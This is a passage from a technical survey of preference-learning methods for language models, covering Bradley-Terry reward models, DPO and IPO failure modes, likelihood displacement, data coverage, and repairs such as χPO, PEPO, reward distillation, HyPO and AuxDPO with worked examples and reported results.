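The rating distribution for a response that divides people can have one peak at a low rating and another at a high one. Such distributions can also represent some preference cycles. If A is rated 2, 4 or 9, B 1, 6 or 8, and C 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But the model draws the two responses' ratings independently, so it cannot represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike C. If reinforcement learning uses only the average rating as its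 reward, the disagreement is lost again.

On four benchmarks that test how well reward models pick the better response, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 percent, against 68.6 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two were built on different base models, so the gap cannot be attributed to the distribution alone. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four, by 4.4 and 0.6 points.

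### Leaving the link function open

If a single score exists and only the logistic curve is wrong, the curve can be estimated from the data. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that people choose $y_1$ over $y_0$ with probability $\Phi\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is an unknown increasing function. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, the DPO derivation goes through as before, and the preference probability becomes

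$$p(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\Psi\big(\ell^*(y_1)-\ell^*(y_0)\big),\qquad \Psi(u)=\Phi(\beta u).$$

Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the label depends on the prompt and both responses only through one number, here the difference of log-ratios. DPO fits the same model with a logistic curve in place of $\Psi$.

Kallus develops three ways to fit it. PSPO alternates between finding the increasing curve that best explains the labels for the current policy and updating the policy with that curve held fixed. OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar indices, inside an objective designed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. RSPO avoids the curve altogether by comparing pairs with other pairs. In its practical form, with $m_i$ the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's in pair $i$, it minimizes

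$$\sum_{i,j}\log\left(1+e^{-(m_i+m_j)}\right),$$

whereas DPO has a term for each $m_i$ alone.

When the curve is unknown, the data no longer determine the scale of the reward, because rescaling the rewards and adjusting the curve to match leaves every probability unchanged. Kallus therefore limits the KL divergence from the reference model and rescales the trained policy to meet that limit. The rescaled policy combines the reference and trained models. Sampling from it token by token requires running both and is only approximate.

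In a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,000 preference pairs, Kallus generated labels as if half the judges were biased toward the first response and half against it. All the methods did well when this bias was zero. As it grew, DPO got worse, while OSPO remained the best throughout. PSPO's results barely changed but were lower than OSPO's. A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, using simulated labels on 5,000 prompts, showed a similar pattern, although RSPO was the most stable of the new methods. None of these methods can handle cyclic preferences, because they all assume that each response has a single score and that the probability of preferring one response to another increases with the difference in their scores.

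### When the right order is enough

Bradley-Terry is easy to defend when only the ranking of responses matters. Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common use of reward models, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves that choice unchanged, so wrong probabilities don't affect it as long as the order is right.

Bradley-Terry scores often rank responses correctly even when the link is wrong. At the maximum-likelihood solution, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number in the data. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores therefore rank responses by average win rate. If people choose by a single score, the average win rate rises with that score, whatever increasing link they use. A wrong link then distorts the distances between responses but not their order, given enough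 data and a separate score for each response. The order is no longer guaranteed to be right if annotators compare some pairs more often than others.

Xu and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on individual instructions contained cycles, but its average verdicts on 20 models contained none. They compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry to the results. The resulting ranking had a 96.4 percent rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, up from 95.0 percent when each model was compared with one fixed opponent. Chatbot Arena also aggregates its votes with Bradley-Terry, which may account for some of the agreement.

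Reinforcement learning on $J$ requires more than the correct order of rewards, because the Gibbs policy also depends on the size of the gaps between them. In the three-response example of the previous section, with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gave B a probability of 0.587. Raising B's reward from 2 to 4 keeps the order the same but increases that probability to 0.913. Kallus makes the same point about methods that match only the direction of each preference. These methods align the policy with some reward that orders the responses correctly, but different rewards with the same order can have different optimal policies.

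## Too few comparisons and missing responses

The gap between two responses' rewards is supposed to reflect how consistently people prefer one to the other, but preference datasets rarely record this. Most pairs have a single label, and almost all possible responses appear in no pair. So even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly, training has to estimate most of these probabilities from a single label, with no direct evidence about responses that nobody compared.

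### One vote and an infinite reward gap

Suppose $n$ people compare two responses and $k$ of them prefer the first. Let $m$ be the gap between the fitted rewards. The average loss is

$$-\frac{k}{n}\log\sigma(m)-\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-k/n$. The best gap is therefore $m=\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is 1.10 for three votes out of four and 4.60 for 99 out of 100. If the vote is unanimous, the derivative is $\sigma(m)-1$, which is negative at every finite $m$. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. A single vote is always unanimous.

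In DPO, $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, so

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\,e^{-m/\beta}.$$

As $m$ grows, the loser's probability goes to zero for any $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only affects how far the policy has moved by the time the gap reaches a given size. At a gap of 4.6, where the loss is about 0.01, the ratio of the loser's probability to the winner's has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{20}$ if $\beta=0.1$, and by a factor of 1.6 if $\beta=10$.

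Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. In the objective $J$, the penalty for always producing the winner is $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x))$. This is finite, so it cannot balance an infinite reward gap.

A few labellers will often all agree by chance, even when people in general don't. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it 51 percent of the time. A single labeller will choose the worse response 20 percent of the time, and DPO will then push the probability of the better one towards zero.

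The best fit for a separate reward model trained on the same votes also has infinite reward gaps. But Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularize reward models, which underfit in practice, so the gaps stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### A finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the repair that Azar and colleagues propose, changes what the policy maximizes. The reward for $y$ becomes $g(y)$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the data. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, no reward gap can be infinite. The Gibbs policy for this reward satisfies

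$$\ell^*(y)-\ell^*(y')=\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\beta}.$$

IPO fits this equation by least squares. The trained policy's difference in log-ratios is $h(y,y')=\ell_\theta(y)-\ell_\theta(y')$. Nobody knows $g$, but Azar and colleagues prove that replacing $g(y)-g(y')$ with a single vote, counted as 1 when the labeller prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise, doesn't change the minimizer.

Each comparison can be read in two orders. With the winner first, the vote is 1 and the target for $h(y_w,y_l)$ is $1/\beta$. With the loser first, the vote is 0 and the target for $h(y_l,y_w)$, which is just $-h(y_w,y_l)$, is 0. Adding the two squared errors, with $h$ short for $h(y_w,y_l)$, gives

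$$\Big(h-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+h^2=2\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{const}.$$

IPO pulls the difference in log-ratios towards $1/(2\beta)$ and penalizes overshooting. If two responses start out equally likely and the vote is unanimous, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.622 at $\beta=1$ and 0.512 at $\beta=10$. DPO's limit is 1 in all three cases. Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small policies over three responses, with one vote per pair and response A beating the other two. DPO converged to always answering A at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when $\beta$ was large. They did not test IPO on language models.

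*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that IPO's fixed target can shrink the gap between two responses when more evidence supports their ranking. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, one labeller prefers A to B, and another prefers B to C. IPO can fit both log-probability gaps exactly to the target of $1/(2\beta)$, so the log-probability of A exceeds that of C by $1/\beta$. If a third label then prefers A to C, this gap shrinks to $2/(3\beta)$, because the loss now pulls it towards $1/(2\beta)$ too.

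### What the pairs leave open

DPO and IPO both fit differences between log-ratios for pairs in the dataset, and neither loss directly constrains anything else. In the earlier example, the three responses A, B and C have $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and rewards $(1,\,2,\,0)$, with $\beta=1$. Suppose people compare only A and B, often enough to reveal the true reward gap of 1. The fitted policy must then make B about 1.63 times as likely as A. Both the optimum $(0.360,\,0.587,\,0.053)$ and the policy $(0.038,\,0.062,\,0.900)$ do this, so they have the same loss. But the second policy produces C, the worst response, 90% of the time, and makes both A and B less likely than they were under the reference.

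Unanimous votes make the problem of having too few comparisons worse. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum for any policy that drives the probability of the losing responses to zero, provided the winning responses keep some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to text outside the dataset.

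How the model generalizes determines which of these policies training finds. If each response had its own score, a gradient step on one pair would raise the winner's score and lower the loser's by the same amount, and the winner's probability would go up. But a language model's responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues give an example in which a model draws each word independently, the winner is "very good film" and the loser is "very bad film". Training raises "good", lowers "bad" and leaves "very" and "film" unchanged, since they appear equally often in both responses. If training continues long enough, almost all the probability ends up on "good good good", and the winner's probability goes to zero.

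### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for preferred responses becoming less likely while the loss falls. Earlier work had attributed this to limited model capacity or interference between training examples, but they found it even with one prompt and one-token responses.

To pick a token, a language model turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and scores each token $v$ by the inner product $\langle W_v,h\rangle$, where $W_v$ is the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. This raises the score of every token whose vector points in that direction, whether or not the token resembles $y^+$.

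In a toy version, each token's vector is a single number that measures how affirmative the token is, with Yes at 2, No at −2 and Never at −3. Their probabilities start at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Training the model to prefer No to Never increases $h$, because $-2-(-3)=1$ is positive. If $h$ increases by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.50 and 0.04. The loss has fallen because No is now 13 times as likely as Never, up from 8 times. But No's probability has dropped from 0.8 to 0.50, and Yes has gained what No lost.

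Razin and colleagues observed this in models from 2024. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
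| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. The first three rows show what Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement. IPO produced similar results, so a finite target does not prevent displacement.

For longer responses, the network produces a vector before each token. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

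$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

When the CHES score is high, the network represents the two responses so similarly that lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other. Razin and colleagues derived the score from a simplified model that treats the hidden vectors as free parameters. To test it on real training runs, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

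Displacement matters most when the preferred response is a refusal. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses per prompt from the model itself, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70 percent of pairs both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

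Training on just the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but above that the rate fell again. Computing the scores takes only one pass over the dataset, so the main drawback is the discarded data. A developer could discard less by collecting pairs whose two responses differ more. DPO on a set of human-labelled responses from a wide range of models caused no displacement.

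A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be a good sign. In an example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), three equally likely responses have rewards 1, 5.5 and 10, and people compare only the first two. If the model's rewards are linear in some feature, and the responses are evenly spaced along it, a gap of 4.5 between the first two implies another 4.5 between the second and the third. The optimal policy moves probability from both compared responses to the third, which is the best. The same generalization that turned No into Yes can move probability to good answers that nobody labelled, and a developer cannot tell from the loss on the training pairs whether probability has moved to better or worse responses.

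### Coverage

Theorists describe missing responses with coverage coefficients. For data sampled from the reference policy, Song and colleagues define global coverage as the existence of a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every prompt, every response and every policy }\pi.$$

The bound must hold for every policy, including one that always produces the reference's least likely response, so $C$ must be at least the inverse of that response's probability under the reference. With $10^{500}$ possible responses, that probability is at most $10^{-500}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{500}$. Local coverage is a weaker condition that requires the bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference.

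Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, needs global coverage for a guarantee, while RLHF with online sampling needs only local coverage. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference gives the third zero probability, so the data never include it. Suppose DPO's implicit reward, with the correct normalizer added back, is too low by a small amount $\epsilon$ on the first two responses. The trained policy then gives those two a combined probability of $e^{-\epsilon/\beta}$ rather than 1, and the rest goes to the third. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 9.5 percent. Since the reference never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and $J=-\infty$, even though the reward was almost right on everything in the data. Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but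 could still be large.

Online RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's outputs stay between $-R$ and $R$, the reference policy scores at least $-R$ on the training objective. The trained policy has to do at least as well, and its expected reward is at most $R$, so

$$R-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge -R,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

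The argument depends on reinforcement learning finding the optimum. Its assumption that rewards are bounded is easier to justify, because developers routinely clip or normalize them, though DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. Even so, a small KL divergence does not rule out a very large probability ratio on some rare response, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in the local condition can be exponentially large.

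### A stronger penalty on large ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore change the penalty. Let $u(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and suppose the fitted reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on responses from the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on responses from $\pi$ is at most

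$$\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(y)].$$

So $C^\pi$ measures how much errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Up to constants it equals the $\chi^2$ divergence, and penalizing that divergence makes the policy avoid responses whose rewards the data cannot support. Researchers call this pessimism. (A $\chi^2$ term also appears unplanned in some methods that replace the normalizer with an average reward.)

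Their method, $\chi^2$-preference optimization (χPO), penalizes the $\chi^2$ and KL divergences together. The KL part is there because a pure $\chi^2$ penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that expresses the reward in terms of the policy. With both, the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\big(u(y)\big)+\text{a constant for the prompt},\qquad \phi(u)=u+\log u.$$

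The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in DPO. The new loss replaces $\log u$ in DPO's loss with $\phi(u)$ and clips extreme margins.

The extra $u$ limits how far any response's probability can rise. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one response has $u\le 1$ and therefore $\phi(u)\le 1$. No other response's reward is more than $R_{\max}$ higher, so every response satisfies $u+\log u\le 1+R_{\max}/\beta$, which implies $u\le 1+R_{\max}/\beta$. The same argument for the KL penalty alone gives $\log u\le R_{\max}/\beta$, so $u$ can be as large as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 11 with the extra $u$ and about 22,000 without it.

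Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, two of them rare. The version here uses 100 preference pairs and $\beta=0.1$. The developer knows that one rare response is excellent and the other is bad, but not which is which. There is a 13 percent chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the data can't show which is better. Suppose this happens and the fitted model favors the bad one.

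| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.934 |
| Rare, excellent | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Rare, bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| Common, bad | 0.490 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

DPO's policy earns an average true reward of 0.20, less than the untrained reference's 0.255. χPO's policy, which uses the same wrong rewards, earns 0.47. DPO also makes both responses that appeared in the data less likely, so this is another way likelihood displacement can happen. Raising $\beta$ helps DPO only up to a point, because a strong penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference. At the best $\beta$, DPO gives the decent response a probability of about 83 percent.

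In general, χPO's shortfall in reward against a comparison policy $\pi'$ is, up to a constant and with high probability, at most

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards. The data need to cover only $\pi'$, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

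The proof assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and that the reference policy generated both responses in each pair. It also requires choosing $\beta$ to suit $C^{\pi'}$, a coefficient developers do not know. Choosing $\beta$ without it still gives a bound, but with $C^{\pi'}$ outside the square root. The policy class must also contain the optimum of the new objective. Without an assumption of this kind, preference training can fail even on unlimited clean data (see the next section).

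### When nobody knows where the responses came from

Developers often train on responses from other companies' models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. χPO then loses its guarantee, because probability ratios to the reference model no longer indicate which responses the data cover.

In February 2026, Barla, Nevali and colleagues proposed an alternative called PEPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO splits the preference data into $L$ parts and trains a separate policy on each, using a slightly more conservative version of DPO's loss. Each policy is a small set of extra weights on the same base model. To generate text, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies gives it, after correcting for each policy's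 normalizer. If one policy gives a response a high probability because a few preferences happened to favour it, the other policies will probably give it a lower one, so disagreement between the policies indicates where the data are sparse.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all responses. PEPO can instead sample a response from one policy and accept it with a probability that depends on the other policies. The main experiments use a faster approximation that applies the minimum token by token.

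Barla and colleagues trained models with DPO and PEPO on UltraFeedback and measured each model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the initial model. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not give its best checkpoint.

| Base model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a likelihood term |
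|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

PEPO also improved on DPO with a 34-billion-parameter model. PEPO's advantage over the other two methods narrowed in a synthetic test where the reference policy did generate the data.

PEPO's guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which every prompt and response has its own parameter. The number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is not useful in practice for language, and the experiments are better evidence for the method. PEPO also generates text more slowly than a single model. Because it doesn't produce a single checkpoint, it suits only the last stage of training. Adding policies does not always help, since each one then sees less data. Two policies worked best for the 7-billion-parameter models.

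### Reward models, likelihood terms and fresh samples

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model but keep the simplicity of offline training. They fit $\hat r$ to the preference pairs and then train the policy to match its gaps, by minimizing

$$\Big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\big(\ell_\theta(y_1)-\ell_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big)^2.$$

Reward-model distillation gives each pair a finite target that, unlike IPO's, can be large for a clear preference and small for a doubtful one. The pairs used to train the policy need no preference labels, so a developer can easily add more. But the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes, and matching the optimum still requires pairs that cover all possible responses.

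Distillation helped most when the preference data were skewed. Fisch and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, using subsets of the data in which the share of labels favouring the longer summary ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Labels in the full data tend to favour longer summaries. In the subsets where they did so half the time or less, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data, distillation helped little. With one reward model, it won 48.2 percent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2 percent. With five, it won 49.7 percent and lost 46.9 percent.

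A simpler fix adds a term to DPO's loss that rewards high probability on the preferred responses, or on samples from the reference model. This directly counteracts likelihood displacement. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, such a term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Earlier proofs that the term makes DPO robust to poor coverage assumed a convex policy class, in which any mixture of two policies is also in the class. Neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without it.

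Offline repairs use only the responses in the dataset. Sampling from the current policy during training shows which responses have become likely. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, uses such samples without labelling them. It keeps DPO's loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses. Generating these responses takes extra time, but the method needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO did better than DPO but worse than PPO. Its win rate was 50.5 percent, compared with 44.4 for DPO, and its divergence from the reference model was 49, compared with 69.

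With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7 percent, against 28.4 for DPO and 26.0 for the original model. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09, no better than before training. Unlabelled samples can keep a policy from drifting, but they don't show which of the new responses people would like. Finding that out requires people to label the responses or a reward model to score them, which brings back much of the work that DPO was designed to avoid.

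## When the model cannot represent the optimal policy

The Gibbs policy maximizes $J$ over every possible distribution on responses. A language model can produce only some of these distributions, because the same weights compute the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan contrasts real models with an ideal "tabular" one, in which each output probability can change independently of the others. A network with ten billion weights is very far from that ideal if each prompt has $10^{500}$ possible responses.

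DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent the Gibbs policy. If it can't, DPO can make a model worse even when human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, and the optimizer finds the global minimum.

### DPO as a projection

Each policy that the network can represent has an implicit reward. Let $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ be the set of all these implicit rewards, $r^*$ the true reward, and $n(x,y,y')$ the number of times people compared $y$ with $y'$ on prompt $x$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the policy with the lowest expected DPO loss has the implicit reward

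$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\beta}\sum_{x,y,y'}n(x,y,y')\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

If people prefer $y$ with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. This equals the entropy of $p$, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence between coin flips with probabilities $p$ and $q$.

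So DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can express. The problem here is that the policy can't express the right scores, even though they exist. Pukdee and colleagues' formula for reward models looks the same, but it applies when no scores can reproduce people's preferences.

As with reward models, how often people compared each pair matters only when an exact fit is impossible. DPO then fits some pairs inaccurately, and the errors fall on the pairs that people rarely compared.

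### One parameter, three responses

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter. Take responses A, B and C with the same rewards as before, $(1,2,0)$, but let the reference be uniform and the policy be

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^{\theta},\,e^{-\theta},\,1)}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}.$$

Training starts at $\theta=0$. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta\cdot(1,-1,0)$ plus a constant. With $\beta=10$, the Gibbs policy is proportional to $(e^{0.1},e^{0.2},1)$. Matching it would require $\theta=0.1$ for A and $\theta=-0.2$ for B, so no single value of $\theta$ works.

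Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A by a reward gap of 1, and the model can reproduce this gap only if $\beta\theta=1$, so $\theta=0.1$. The policy becomes $(0.367,\,0.301,\,0.332)$. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 1.000 to 0.968. This is worse than likelihood displacement, in which both responses in a pair can lose probability, because A has gained almost exactly the probability that B lost.

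The outcome depends on the mix of comparisons. In the table, $J$ uses the true rewards, and the untrained policy scores 1.000 on both measures.

| Comparisons | θ | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C only | 0.100 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| A–C ten times as often as each other pair | 0.040 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| B–C only | −0.200 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
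| Best policy in the class | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

Comparing only B and C raises the expected reward, but the policy moves further than the KL penalty justifies, so $J$ drops.

More clean data would not fix these problems. The table already assumes exact preference probabilities, as if each pair had infinitely many labels, so more comparisons in the same proportions would give the same $\theta$. Poor coverage is not the cause either. In the second row, people compare every pair, and the example satisfies Song and colleagues' global coverage condition with $C=3$ because the reference gives each response a probability of 1/3.

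Changing the proportions can help, but the right proportions depend on the true reward, which nobody knows. Even equal proportions can lower the expected reward. For example, when $\beta=1$ and the reference policy has $\theta=2$, which means it answers A 87 percent of the time, DPO on balanced comparisons lowers $\theta$ to 1.57 and the expected reward from 0.899 to 0.869, although the best policy in the class has $\theta$ above 2.

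Two-stage RLHF avoids the failure if its reward model is accurate. The second stage maximizes $J$ over the policies that the network can represent, which include the starting policy, so the exact optimum can't score lower than the starting policy. This advantage comes entirely from the reward model being less restricted than the policy. A reward model that could only output multiples of $(1,-1,0)$ would learn the same wrong reward from the A–C comparisons, and reinforcement learning on it would also end at $\theta=0.1$.

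### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, starts from what RLHF does near the reference. When $\beta$ is large the policy barely moves, so we can replace the expected reward with a linear approximation and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at the reference parameters $\theta_0$. The best policy in the class is then approximately

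$$\theta^*=\theta_0+\frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,g^\top\big],$$

where the expectations are over prompts and the reference policy's responses. (If $F$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

The reward enters this formula only through $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*g]$, so adding any function $\delta(x,y)$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\delta g]=0$ to the reward leaves $\theta^*$ unchanged. These functions form a null space, which contains the differences between responses that the policy cannot act on, at least for small changes.

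In the example with the uniform reference, $g=(1,-1,0)$, so the null space contains every $\delta$ that gives A and B the same value. The formula yields $\theta^*=-0.05$, close to the exact $-0.053$, and the true reward splits into

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The first part is the implicit reward of the policy with $\theta=-0.05$, up to a constant. The second is in the null space. DPO cannot represent the second part, so it distorts $\theta$ to fit people's preference for A over C.

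AuxDPO gives it somewhere to go. It trains $\delta$ alongside the policy, replacing DPO's margin with

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l),$$

and keeps $\delta$ in the null space. The two parts together can then fit every preference exactly, whatever the mix of comparisons. Without the null-space constraint, $\delta$ could explain all the preferences by itself and the policy could stay at the reference. The data still have to include enough different pairs. If people compare only A and C, every value of $\theta$ fits perfectly with a suitable $\delta$.

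In practice, AuxDPO uses two auxiliary variables per preference pair and adds a penalty on the squared length of the average of $\delta g$ over the dataset. Computing the penalty requires the reference model's gradient for each response, which DPO does not need.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The table shows the percentage that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training on UltraFeedback or on some of MMLU-Pro's own questions. Before training, the model answered 25.4 percent correctly.

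| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO with a likelihood term | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

They also measured how often three models gave the better of two responses a higher probability. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 8 percent relative to the untrained model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 percent. AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter, as one would expect if the problem is a restricted policy class.

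These gains are large, but I doubt the theory explains all of them. Its guarantee holds for sufficiently large $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the local formula gives $\theta^*=-5$ in the three-response example, but the true optimum is about $-20$, although both policies answer B more than 99 percent of the time. The average of $\delta g$ also estimates the right expectation only if the responses come from the reference policy, and UltraFeedback's do not.

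When the network has many more weights than the dataset has responses, the gradients $g$ of the training responses can be linearly independent, and then the only $\delta$ that satisfies the constraint exactly is zero. For large models, the implementation penalizes violations batch by batch and adds a term to stop $\delta$ from collapsing to zero. The auxiliary variables may therefore help in some other way, for instance by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

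### Which class is too small

The reward class, like the policy class, can be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes both cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization, and measures policies by $J$ under the true reward.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the Gibbs policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
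| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the reward class matches the implicit rewards; otherwise either can win |

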